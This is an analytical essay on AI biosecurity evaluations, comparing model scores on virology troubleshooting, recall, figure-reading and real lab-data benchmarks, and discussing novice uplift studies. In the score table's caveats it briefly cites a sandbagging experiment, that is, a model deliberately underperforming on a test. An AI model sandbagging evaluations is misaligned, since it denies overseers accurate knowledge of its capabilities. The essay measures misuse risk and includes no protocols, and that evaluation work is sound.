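If laboratory judgement is harder for models to learn than textbook facts, their scores on troubleshooting tests and image-based tasks should have risen more slowly than their recall scores. Such a lag would support the sceptics, because it would suggest that models have difficulty with practical know-how even after a specialist has put it into words, and that developers have more time than the recall scores imply.

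### The scores by date

In June 2025, Ho and Berg plotted scores on eleven biology and chemistry tests. All the data for four of them came from a 2025 comparison by Lenni Justen, including the data for the biology part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. In early 2023, the best models scored below human experts on most of the eleven tests. By mid-2025, they clearly outscored the experts on most and were close to a perfect score on many. Of the three tests that companies used most, VCT was the only one where the best scores were still well below the maximum.

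The table combines these results with later ones.

| Test | Dated results | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology (recall, 2021) | Largely saturated by June 2025 | Probably passed by June 2025 |
| WMDP-Bio (recall, March 2024) | 81.6% (GPT-4, March 2024); 84.8% on WMDP (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Probably passed by June 2025 |
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice (July 2024) | 78% (o3, April 2025) | 79%, matched or passed by May 2025 |
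| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Below 42% (all models tested, August 2025); 43.8% (GPT-5.3-Codex, early 2026) | 42% for the median scientist, passed by early 2026; 54% for the consensus |
| FigQA (figures, July 2024) | Well below experts (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | Opus 4 had not passed it |
| Gryphon set (tacit knowledge and troubleshooting) | Between 63% and 80% (o3, August 2025); 63% to 90% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, passed by July 2025; 80% for the consensus, unconfirmed |
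| VCT (troubleshooting, April 2025) | 33.6% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024); 43.8% (o3, April 2025); 52.0% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | 22.1%, passed in February 2024 |

Some of these entries are less reliable than others. Astra's WMDP score comes from OpenAI's sandbagging experiment and may include questions outside biology. Astra's score on the Gryphon set is given as a range because it depends on whether refusals count as wrong or right. The GPT-5.3-Codex score is second-hand, and its 1.8-point lead over the median scientist is well within the margin of error for a 108-question test.

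The newest VCT scores differ. In April 2026, SecureBio gave a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 all 322 questions, including the images. The model scored 52.0%, the highest SecureBio had measured for any model. A month later, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models, without naming them.

The top of that range matches a score of 61.0% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking on LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test* page, which collects published results. But xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) dates from November 2025, five months before SecureBio called 52.0% a record. LLM Stats lists VCT as a text test, although about two-thirds of its questions have an image. The higher scores may come from the 101 text-only questions or from an easier answer format. SecureBio may also never have tested Grok 4.1. The 52.0% score is safer to compare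 with o3's 43.8%, because SecureBio reported both for the full test.

### Points, log-odds and the date of passing experts

A gain of ten points means different things at different places on the scale. A model that goes from 85% to 95% gets rid of two-thirds of its mistakes, whereas one that goes from 45% to 55% gets rid of fewer than a fifth. Log-odds take this into account. If *p* is the share of questions a model answers correctly, its log-odds are

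ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

The two gains are then

85% to 95%: ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 2.94 − 1.73 ≈ 1.2

45% to 55%: ln(0.55/0.45) − ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.4

A recall score near the top of its scale could rise by fewer points than a troubleshooting score in the middle and still rise more in log-odds.

VCT and WMDP have the dated scores needed for this comparison, and a third test, SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), provides a check on VCT. SecureBio modelled MBCT on VCT, but it covers the routine methods of any molecular biology laboratory and has no images. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that experts averaged 32.5% on MBCT and that the best of the mid-2025 models they ran scored 49.2%. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint that SecureBio tested in April 2026 scored 56.2%.

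| Test | Period | Points a year | Log-odds a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | October 2024 to April 2025 | 20 | 0.86 |
| VCT | April 2025 to April 2026 | 8 | 0.33 |
| MBCT | Mid-2025 to April 2026 | About 8 | About 0.3 |
| WMDP | March 2024 to September 2026 | 1.3 | 0.09 |

Recall scores rose the slowest by either measure, the opposite of what the sceptics would expect. This is mostly because GPT-4 already scored 81.6% on WMDP-Bio when the test came out, which left later models little room to improve.

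Log-odds don't fully correct for the ceiling, because some of the questions that models still get wrong may be flawed. If 10% of all the questions had a wrong answer key, a perfect model would score 90%. Measured against that ceiling, the rise from 81.6% to 84.8% would be about 0.2 log-odds a year instead of 0.09. That is still slower than the rise on VCT, but the gap is much smaller.

A fairer comparison is how fast models' scores rose through the middle range of each test. On WMDP-Bio, models had passed that range before anyone wrote the questions. Even Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 65.5% before unlearning in Li and colleagues' experiment. The table therefore can't show that models learned troubleshooting faster than they had learned facts, only that VCT scores kept rising at a decent pace after recall scores had flattened.

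The rise in VCT scores seems to have slowed after o3, from about 20 points a year to 8. But two short periods don't establish a trend, and the first rate would have been noticeably different if a slightly better model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been available in October 2024.

VCT's all-or-nothing scoring also inflates its yearly gain in points. Each question has four to ten statements, according to Zhang and colleagues. If each had five, o3 would have judged about 84.8% of statements correctly and GPT-5.5 about 87.7%. Measured by statement, the year's gain would be 3 points instead of 8. In log-odds it would be 0.25 instead of 0.33, so log-odds depend much less on the scoring format.

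Another way to measure speed is to count the months between a test's launch and the first model to pass its expert baseline. Claude Opus 4 matched or passed the ProtocolQA baseline about ten months after the test's launch, but was still well below the FigQA baseline. On VCT, the count is negative because, according to SecureBio, Gemini 1.5 Pro had overtaken the median virologist by February 2024, fourteen months before the test came out.

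All three measures suggest that VCT scores did not rise more slowly than recall scores, but none is strong evidence. Recall scores had little room to rise in points or log-odds, and the number of months from launch depends mostly on when someone wrote the test.

Tests where the model has to write its own diagnosis are better evidence of a lag. By May 2025, models could match experts at picking the right remedy in ProtocolQA. Three months later, every model OpenAI tested was still below the median scientist on the open-ended version and below the 36.4% threshold on TroubleshootingBench. By September 2026, Astra had exceeded three of OpenAI's four thresholds for helping novices, all except the one for the Gryphon set, so the three probably included both of these tests.

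Models therefore became able to write a good diagnosis between a few months and a little over a year after they could recognise one. This lag is short, and it may reflect answer formats as much as laboratory judgement.

### Harder tests, different experts and refusals

Test writers usually aim for questions that current models get wrong. This gives newer tests a low starting score and can make a newer model seem better than an older one when it isn't. Suppose two equally good models each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, with about 25 of them the same. If the writers drop every question the older model got right, it scores zero on the rest, while the newer model gets about half of them right and seems far better.

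This should affect VCT less than it affects many tests, because SecureBio filtered the questions by giving them to non-experts with a search engine. LABBench2 was meant to be a harder version of an existing test, so its lower scores don't mean that models became worse at reading protocols or figures.

Expert baselines also vary in how much help the experts had. Zhang and colleagues' experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and help from colleagues. In a real laboratory, people often ask a colleague first. The baseline from a consensus of experts is higher than the baseline from an individual expert, by 12 points on open-ended ProtocolQA and 17 points on the Gryphon set.

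The choice matters even more for VCT. Hindustan Times describes scores of 55% to 61% as on a par with teams of top virologists. If that is right, models passed a typical individual in early 2024 but took about two more years to match such a team. The earlier date is more useful for judging whether a model can replace one helpful colleague, and the later one for judging whether it can provide the shared knowledge of a whole laboratory.

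How refusals are counted can even determine whether scores appear to rise or fall from one model to the next. World Class Biology, another SecureBio test, asks for written answers about advanced biology that only a handful of experts know. On the questions each model answered, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% and the newer GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 53.2%. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 refused only 4.9%. If refusals count as wrong, GPT-5.4 scores about 48% and GPT-5.5 scores at least 51%.

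Counting refusals as wrong understates the ability of a model that could have answered some of those questions correctly, while leaving them out inflates the score of a model that refuses the hardest questions. The Gryphon set can't show whether models have improved quickly or slowly since 2025. The gap between Astra's two scores on it is about 1.7 log-odds, five times VCT's gain over a year. The set also has only 60 questions, so even without refusals a score near 80% would have a margin of error of about ten points.

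Some of these problems would disappear if one organisation ran every model in the same way. SecureBio now does this for models from nine companies and publishes the results on a dashboard covering more than three years and over a dozen measures. This prevents a change of settings from looking like a change in ability, but the tests still differ from one another.

### Whether images held the scores back

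Claude Opus 4 scored well below people on FigQA but not on the other LAB-Bench sets that Anthropic used, which is the clearest sign that image scores lagged. Each comparison was with people who took the same questions, so the gap shows that Opus 4 was particularly weak with figures, not just that figures are hard for everyone.

That weakness might have little to do with biology. A model that misreads a small axis label will get the question wrong even if it could otherwise interpret the experiment correctly. Better vision, or a tool that lets the model enlarge part of the figure, could then raise the score suddenly without any new biological knowledge. Image scores might therefore rise in steps, so slow progress in one year would be weak evidence of slow progress in the next.

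VCT scores show no comparable lag. Most VCT questions include images and no MBCT questions do, but scores on the two tests rose at about the same rate between 2025 and 2026. If images had slowed models' progress, VCT scores should have risen more slowly. The comparison is rough because the tests cover different techniques and the 2025 scores come from different evaluations.

A high score on a "multimodal" test is weak evidence that a model can interpret images, because the model may be able to answer without them. On SecureBio's private virology questions, which OpenAI calls multimodal, gpt-oss-120b beat the human average even though it accepts only text. Either OpenAI left out the images or the written descriptions were often enough to find the answer.

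Mixing scores from the full test and its text-only part could also create a false trend. Suppose a model scores 61% on VCT's text-only questions and 52% on the whole test. It would then have answered about 48% of the image questions correctly, 13 points below its text-only score. Anyone who compared last year's full score with this year's text-only score would see a 9-point rise even if the model had not improved.

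SecureBio also reports anecdotal evidence of improvement. Its experts showed the GPT-5.5 checkpoint two figures from an unpublished study, which it can't have seen in training. The model interpreted both correctly and more completely than GPT-5.4 had. But these were finished figures, and two are far too few to measure a rate of improvement.

### RAND's item response study

Average scores treat every question alike, which is partly why tests are so hard to compare. Ellison and colleagues looked at individual tasks instead, to find out what they could learn from benchmark data about new AI capabilities. They combined item response theory with a taxonomy for interpreting the tasks, and compared successive generations of models.

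In a common version of item response theory, each model has an ability *θ*. Each question has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is its power to separate stronger models from weaker ones. The chance of a correct answer is

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Rearranging this gives ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a*(*θ* − *b*). On any one question, a given gain in ability therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds whatever the model's starting ability, which is a good reason to measure gains in log-odds rather than points.

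The following invented example shows what happens to three questions when a model's ability rises from 3 to 4.

| Question | Difficulty | Discrimination | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 1 | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| Hard | 3.5 | 1 | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| Hard but poorly discriminating | 3.5 | 0.2 | 47.5% | 52.5% |

The improvement barely changes the score on the easy question. In this statistical model, the information a question provides about ability is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), so a question that an AI model has a 50% chance of answering is about five times as informative as one it has a 95% chance of answering. A better model also gains little on the third question, perhaps because its wording is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong. VCT questions on which models consistently disagree with the key might follow this pattern.

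*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) offers some indirect support for Ellison and colleagues' finding that many questions no longer distinguish between AI models. It fitted similar statistical models to results from 192 AI models on eight safety tests with 5,255 questions. About ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the score on several of the tests. Those tests covered harmful compliance, excessive refusal and truthfulness, so the result may not apply to biology tests.

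RAND also found that recent gains were concentrated in hard tasks. This is not very surprising, because a model that improves has already mastered the easy questions and, as the example shows, gains most on those near its own level. It matters more that the hard tasks seem relevant to risk, but that judgment depends on the researchers' theory of what matters, which novices' results in the lab have not yet confirmed.

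Even so, the finding is evidence against a simple lag in which models improve only at easy recall, because the gains also reached these harder tasks. World Class Biology provides similar evidence. It mainly tests rare knowledge, yet the best models score only a little over half, about the same as on VCT. A question's difficulty may therefore matter more than whether it asks for a fact or a diagnosis.

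A single ability score can't show whether troubleshooting and image reading improve separately from recall or whether those questions are simply harder, because it is calculated by assuming that one skill explains every answer. The research institute Ai2 has developed a version of the method, BenchMIRT, that can separate several abilities within a test. Using it on biology questions with and without images could show which explanation is right.

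### Troubleshooting and images separately

Troubleshooting scores did not rise more slowly than recall scores over the period for which both have dated results. VCT scores kept rising while recall scores stayed near their ceiling, and models outscored individual virologists surprisingly early. Models took longer to write a correct diagnosis than to choose one, but the best model had probably closed that gap by September 2026. A sceptic can still reasonably argue that troubleshooting tests miss what matters in a laboratory, but cannot cite slow progress on them as evidence.

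It is less certain whether image scores rose more slowly. At least one leading model was clearly weak at reading figures in 2025, so image scores probably lagged for a while. There is no good evidence that they have risen more slowly since, and the steady rise in VCT scores is mild evidence that they haven't. However, most of the test images were chosen by someone who already knew what they showed.

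## Whether tests built on real laboratory data show a remaining gap

Between August and November 2026, three organisations published tests based on records of real experiments instead of questions invented by specialists. The model gets protocols, measurements or images from those experiments, with less guidance about which parts matter. If models know the biology but lack practical judgement, they should do worse on these tests, especially on the parts that need judgement.

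No model comes close to full marks on any of the three tests. It is less clear whether skilled biologists would do much better, and models lost some marks for more mundane reasons than poor judgement.

### Adapting a protocol

Laboratories often change published protocols to suit their own equipment, supplies or goals. Scientists who use Benchling's software platform leave a record of these changes. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) compared published protocols with scientists' adapted versions and turned the differences into 149 tasks from 96 protocols.

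The model gets the published protocol and a question worded the way a scientist would ask it. It can search the internet and writes its answer in free text. Some tasks involve checking a plan, others interpreting a result or working out why an experiment failed. At least two scientists with doctorates reviewed each task.

As an invented example, suppose a student wants to move the cells from the flask example into a flask ten times the size. Any model will say that the student needs more medium. Someone who has done it would add that the student needs more cells to start with, and that the old feeding schedule may no longer work. A marking scheme might give these three points weights of 2, 5 and 3, and a grader then awards 0, 1 or 2 marks for each. An answer that fully covers the first point, half covers the second and misses the third scores

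(2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 3 × 0) / (2 × (2 + 5 + 3)) = 9/20 = 45%

A model could therefore average 45% by giving a sensible but incomplete answer to every task, without fully solving any of them.

Claude Opus 5 averaged 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Opus 5 scored between 56% and 64% in all nine areas of biology and never refused a question, so neither refusals nor weakness in one field explains its lost marks.

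Sivakumar and colleagues looked through the failures and found that models did fairly well at reasoning from experimental evidence to a conclusion, but worse when the task called for an expert's sense of the "most likely" or "best" approach. Singhal's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* gives examples of models taking an instrument's reading at face value without considering calibration, or treating a sample as pure despite visible signs that it isn't. These mistakes look a lot like gaps in weak tacit knowledge, because a supervisor would correct them in passing and most protocols wouldn't mention them. But this evidence comes from an informal reading of the failures.

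The models could often do better than their average. If a perfect judge picked the best of ten answers to each question, Opus 5 would score 75.3%. An experienced biologist might get some of that benefit by comparing answers, but a novice would struggle to tell which was best.

The exact scores also depend on the grader, another AI model called GPT-5.6 Terra. When Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 of the tasks, the average score across all nine models rose from 41.4% to 47.1%. Opus 5's own score rose the most, from 55.0% to 65.6%. Sivakumar and colleagues call the difference between graders insignificant, but their 95% interval for the average rise is 3.8 to 7.8 points, which excludes zero. Opus 5 comes first with either grader, but its reported score of 59.2% could easily have been several points higher with a different one.

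### Choosing the next experiment

Gamow Labs, which makes biology tasks for AI developers, has a test called LabBench. It is unrelated to LAB-Bench, the older FutureHouse set that includes ProtocolQA and FigQA. *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) announced a set of 2,457 questions, whereas *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) uses only 20 tasks, each much larger.

Each task recreates a decision that a drug discovery or genomics laboratory had to make. The AI agent (a model that can use tools and work through many steps) gets the records available at the time, but not the laboratory's interpretation or decision, and must commit to a next step. Graders mark the answer against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. There are 406 criteria across all the tasks.

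Five agents attempted each task once. GPT-6 Astra passed 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 40.5%, while the other three scored between 18.4% and 29.6%. With only 20 tasks, the 95% intervals for the top two agents run from the low 30s to the high 40s.

Agents passed 47% of the criteria that required them to identify something, compared with 21% of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. No agent passed any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. Reilly and colleagues conclude that agents excel at interpreting experiments but don't choose well.

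"Excel" overstates a score of 47%. Astra passed about 3% of the 70 criteria on experiment design. Even without those, it passed only about half. It passed 52% of the criteria for the core decision in each task, so it sometimes chose correctly.

The most striking result may depend on very few decisions. The tasks that Gamow classes as design tasks have 61 criteria in total, which means there are only three such tasks. If most of the 13 criteria about the first experiment come from those tasks, an agent could have failed them all with three wrong choices.

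A marking scheme based on one laboratory is also least fair when it grades the choice of what to do next. Two competent biologists will usually agree on what a measurement is, but they may well disagree about the next step. The laboratory may have picked an experiment because a machine was free that week. Biologists from elsewhere would probably lose marks on the same criteria, so one would expect a large gap between identifying and choosing even if the agents had excellent judgement.

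OpenAI's MedChemBench partly avoids this problem. It has 99 problems from published drug research and grades some answers against later measurements. *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* reports that GPT-6 Astra was best at working out molecular structures and explaining evidence, and had more trouble selecting compounds and predicting their properties. This suggests that choosing compounds is harder for models, not just harder to grade. But Astra earned 83.3% of the credit overall, so the difficulty doesn't always leave a large gap.

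### What one sentence of help changed

LabBench has 406 criteria, 182 of which no agent passed. This could mean that many of the 182 were unreasonable. Reilly and colleagues tested this possibility on five core decisions that every agent had got wrong. They gave Astra one extra sentence in each task, pointing it towards evidence it already had without stating the answer. Astra then got all five right.

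| Decision | Task score without the hint | Task score with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Which two experiments to run next | 20% | 75% |
| Whether a model of chromosome structure holds up | 23% | 64% |
| Which RNA transcripts might code for proteins | 50% | 82% |
| How to weigh DNA patterns across datasets | 35% | 60% |
| How to prepare DNA for sequencing | 35% | 40% |

Reilly and colleagues say the hints add no biology and only redirect attention. They think the models have the knowledge but don't reliably recall it when needed.

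Something similar could happen with the flask. A model will answer yes if asked whether a colleague's healthy cultures make the shared bottle an unlikely cause of the problem. But if the same model is given six pages of laboratory notes that mention the healthy cultures once, it might miss their relevance and still identify the bottle as the cause.

Alternatively, the hints may have given the answers away. This is quite plausible for the first decision in the table. One compound had set off an unusually strong signal inside cells, and nobody had tested whether the signal caused the effect under study. Four of the five agents had already designed that test but ranked it second. The hint was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." For those four agents, this was close to an instruction to move the test to first place.

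The hint about preparing DNA is better evidence of hidden knowledge. The agents had to compare traces showing the sizes of DNA fragments in different samples. All five chose a sample with a larger main peak and overlooked a broad shoulder of uncut DNA beside it. The hint was to judge each trace by its "whole size distribution". This suggested that the peak alone was misleading, but Astra still had to know that a shoulder was a bad sign. The score on that task rose by only five points, or about one criterion, so the hint seems to have corrected the choice of sample but little else.

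Luck is unlikely to explain all five successes. If Astra had a 30% chance of getting each decision right without help, it would get all five right only about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). But Astra ran each hinted task only once, so luck could explain one or two of the successes.

A few easy controls would help separate the two readings. One is to add a useless sentence, such as "consider all the evidence carefully", and see whether Astra improves anyway. Another is to give the hinted tasks to intelligent people who know no biology. If they often pick the right answer too, the hint supplied most of what was needed to answer.

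The two readings have much the same implications for a novice. Whoever wrote the hints knew the answer and could see which clue mattered. A supervisor who tells a student to look at the whole curve has already done the hard part of the diagnosis. A trained biologist could sometimes write such a hint but a novice couldn't, which is another reason to expect people with some training to gain more from these models.

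The experiment also makes scores on ordinary troubleshooting tests a little less impressive, because a well-written question works as a hint. Astra averaged 33% on the five tasks without the hints and 64% with them. Those five tasks are not a fair sample, but the difference gives a rough idea of how much a good question can raise a score.

But the gap may be easy to close. Distinguishing a cause from something that merely accompanies it is a general rule of science, and anyone could paste twenty such rules into a prompt. A developer could also train a model to apply them without being prompted. If the whole list helped as much as the one right hint, novices would no longer need a supervisor to choose the hint. Adding a single well-chosen sentence doesn't test whether the whole list would help as much.

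### Reading gels and counting colonies

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks on raw data. OpenAI argues that tests based on images selected for papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work, which includes failed experiments and conflicting observations.

OpenAI made the test with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, models get gels, plates of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings from real experiments. They have to interpret the data, spot errors and judge whether the evidence is strong enough to support a conclusion.

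On BioBasicsBench, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available credit, compared with 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. That is a rise of about 0.94 in log-odds, nearly three times the gain in the best VCT score between April 2025 and April 2026. The comparison is loose because BioBasicsBench gives partial credit. Even so, the rise is evidence against the idea that models can barely learn to read messy data.

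The remaining failures were fairly basic. In one task, Astra had to pick a bacterial colony based on a gel. It told the two band patterns apart but matched them to the wrong samples, so it picked the wrong colony. In another, it had to count the colonies on a plate. It missed some and counted some empty spots as colonies, and its total was about 12% too high.

Astra made more counting mistakes than the 12% error reflects, because the colonies it missed partly cancel out the ones it counted by mistake. If the plate had 100 colonies and Astra missed 8, it must have counted 20 that weren't there, for a total of 28 mistakes.

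OpenAI cautions that a higher score doesn't mean a model can make reliable judgements in a laboratory. It says models still need to improve at interpreting images, checking controls (samples with a known result, which show whether an experiment worked) and considering the experiment's context.

Some of the remaining gap is a problem with vision more than judgement. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) gave models 161 tasks based on working images from the biotechnology industry, including gels, micrographs and DNA maps. The models couldn't interpret the images accurately, although relevant experts found the tasks straightforward. On VCT, by contrast, models outperformed experts. Models therefore seem to be weakest at reading the kinds of images that biologists routinely work with.

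*BIABench* (2026), a test in which agents work from raw microscope images to a study's conclusion, attributes their remaining gap with experts to complex data, unreliable performance and poor checking of their own work. Better vision would help with complex data, but it wouldn't make an agent recheck its work, which is how a person may notice a miscounted plate.

### Compared with whom

Sivakumar and colleagues did not have human experts take BenchBench-Protocol, and Reilly and colleagues compare agents only with one another, so it is unclear how much of the models' shortfall from 100% is a gap between models and people. Expert reviewers approved the tasks in both tests, but approving an answer is much easier than producing one. Biologists might score well below 100% on another laboratory's decisions, as virologists did on VCT, and might even score below Opus 5.

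Singhal acknowledges that Benchling had to separate a scientist's "idiosyncratic decisions" from sound reasoning. The reviewers probably caught the worst cases, such as a change someone made only because a bottle was empty. They were less likely to catch a sensible choice when several others would have been equally sensible.

Both tests were also designed to be hard. Sivakumar and colleagues selected difficult tasks and warn that the scores may not reflect the routine adjustments that make up most laboratory work. Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that an AI solver passed too easily. These choices partly explain the low scores.

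Tests that don't use real laboratory records can also produce low scores. OpenAI's LifeSciBench consists of 750 tasks that scientists wrote themselves, and LabCritics' *LifeSciBench* reports that GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life-science model, fully passed only 36.1% of them. Full passes are harder to get than partial credit, so this figure isn't comparable with the others. But it suggests that open-ended tasks with detailed marking schemes produce low scores wherever the tasks come from.

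Newer tests try to grade models against experimental outcomes rather than a laboratory's decisions. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's Bio-Probe, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis. The correct answer doesn't depend on any laboratory's preferences, and no model can have read it online. But with only 21 results, an accuracy of 65% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

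*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) lets agents design their own experiments in 52 tasks from several sciences. A second AI agent simulates the laboratory's readings from real records. The tested agent then reports its findings, which are scored on how well they match a hidden answer from the records. An agent could therefore earn full marks with an experiment that the original scientists never considered, provided the simulated readings are accurate.

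The companies behind the three main tests have something to gain from the results. Benchling offers to help other companies evaluate AI, and Gamow is looking for partners to buy more tasks like the ones in LabBench. Both benefit if models have a gap that laboratory data could fill. OpenAI trains the models it tests and benefits from showing that they have improved. Gamow and OpenAI both found models better at explaining evidence than at choosing what to do with it, and this finding is slightly easier to trust because their interests differ.

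None of the three tests covers work specific to misuse, which makes them safer to publish but harder to apply to misuse risk. Most molecular biology projects involve reading gels and checking controls, so a model that is bad at these tasks would be a poor assistant for nearly any purpose. LabBench is less relevant because its decisions come from open research questions. Someone repeating an established technique would face fewer such decisions, so a low LabBench score is less reassuring. BenchBench-Protocol is somewhere in between, since even an established technique usually needs adapting.

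### Judgement in the records and skill outside them

Tests on real laboratory records cover weak tacit knowledge more fully than recall tests do, because to do well a model has to recognise an ambiguous result, decide whether to trust it and choose a sensible next step.

The records still come from skilled people. A professional's gel usually has labelled lanes and the right controls, while a novice's may have neither. Singhal mentions that models miss subtle changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment. These changes rarely appear in records because the person who made them usually didn't notice. In the flask example, the student would write "changed medium" and leave out the sleeve.

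A chemistry test called AISLE comes closer to presenting models with a fault that nobody has written down. DeepTech深科技 reports that its organisers had seven models direct experiments in automated laboratories, and that in some runs the pipetting became inaccurate partway through without the models being told. The models got back on target in 12 of the 20 affected runs. In one affected run, Claude repeated an old recipe, saw that the result had changed and correctly concluded that something in the system was different, but it kept combining measurements from before and after the change until the last round. Kimi, another model, noticed the inconsistency but dismissed it as noise.

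Claude's mistake resembles the ones in LabBench, except that Claude had found the crucial clue by itself and still didn't act on it consistently. A model would mislead a novice in the same way if it correctly suspected a faulty pipette but kept basing its advice on the bad measurements.

None of these tests can measure somatic knowledge. By the time a model is shown a gel, someone has already prepared the samples, loaded them without spilling and run the gel for the right length of time. In AISLE, machines rather than people did the physical handling.

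## Whether high model scores carry over to novices

In February 2026, two research groups published studies of novices using AI models. The models helped novices a great deal on written biology tests, but eight weeks with models made no clear difference to how many people finished the laboratory work. Both groups used models from mid-2025, so model generation can't explain the difference in results.

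### Novices taking the written tests

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at SecureBio or the data company Scale AI, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people who had studied subjects such as English, film and psychology answered the question sets, including VCT. They alternated between tasks with only internet access and tasks where they could also use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because each person worked both ways, differences in ability between people largely cancel out. Another 47 people who could program did longer computer tasks, lasting up to 13 hours, and each worked either only with models or only without them.

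On VCT, the novices scored much higher with models (27.7%) than with the internet alone (5.1%). If every question had five statements and mistakes were independent, the share of statements they judged correctly also rose substantially, from about 55%, which is close to chance, to 77%.

Across all the tasks, Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is a ratio of odds, not of scores. They put accuracy without a model at about 5%, which gives

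odds without a model: 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053

odds with a model: 0.053 × 4.16 ≈ 0.22

accuracy with a model: 0.22/1.22 ≈ 18%

The novices were therefore about three and a half times as accurate, which is still impressive.

The novices also beat the virologists on VCT, 27.7% to 22.2%, but this lead is less certain. They answered only 60 of the questions, with two people assigned to each, and even 120 answers would give a margin of error of about 8 points. They also had up to an hour and a half for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. On MBCT, the test of routine molecular biology, the experts scored higher, 32.5% to 25.3%. Models probably raised these novices to roughly a specialist's score on VCT, but the evidence that the novices exceeded it is weak.

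The models didn't help on one long written task, for which every participant received the key scientific paper. People with models scored 53.4% and people without them scored 58.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that because people were given the paper, they mainly had to read rather than search. If so, some of the benefit on other tasks may have come from help with finding information. Such help can't fully explain the benefit on VCT, though, because SecureBio had removed the questions that non-experts could answer with a web search.

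### A model's score and a novice's score with it

Hindustan Times correctly reports the novices' score as 28% but compares it with scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models working alone. The novices never had those models, so the comparison overstates how much of a model's ability they waste. One model they could use, o3, had scored 43.8% on the full test. The novices scored about 16 points below o3, compared with about 30 points below the latest models.

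The gap also varies a lot from test to test.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 27.7% | 43.8% (o3, full test) |
| MBCT | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

The last row, where people and models seem to do better together than the best model could alone, covers only 18 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. A score of 27.8% means five correct answers. A few participants had also found questions from the test online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early.

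Novices who had o3 available scored 27.7% on the VCT, lower than o3 itself, even though they could have pasted in each question and copied the answer. Some used weaker models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled a third of all messages, more than any other model. Novices also overruled the models at times. They would have scored 27.7% if they had copied o3's answer on about 58% of the questions and matched their unaided score of 5.1% on the rest.

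Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models scored better. Most participants tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared different models' answers. Checking is sensible, but a novice who checks may replace a right answer with a wrong one. When people with models were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. (All-or-nothing scoring probably accounts for some of this.)

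On a written test, then, a novice could often have scored higher by pasting the question into the model and submitting its answer. At the bench, the student with the cloudy flask has no question to paste in, and must decide what to tell the model and then how to act on its reply.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, put 153 novices in a laboratory for 39 sessions of four hours each. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus, all done with harmless materials. The participants had to pipette accurately, keep cells alive (cell culture), join pieces of DNA (cloning), produce a harmless virus and measure an amount of RNA. The core sequence was cell culture, cloning and virus production.

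Most participants were undergraduates. About half studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The organisers randomly assigned 77 participants to use models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everybody first had four hours of training in using language models.

The organisers gave participants goals but no instructions. They had to work out a method, choose what they needed from a list that included irrelevant items, and learn to use the equipment. They could retry a task as often as they liked, but couldn't ask anyone for help. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group each person was in. Kathleen Vogel, who sat on the trial's advisory board, and SecureBio's Jasper Götting, who sat on its adjudication committee, have rather different views of the risk.

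| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, people who attended nearly every session | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The main outcome shows no sign of uplift. The first P value means that if models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time.

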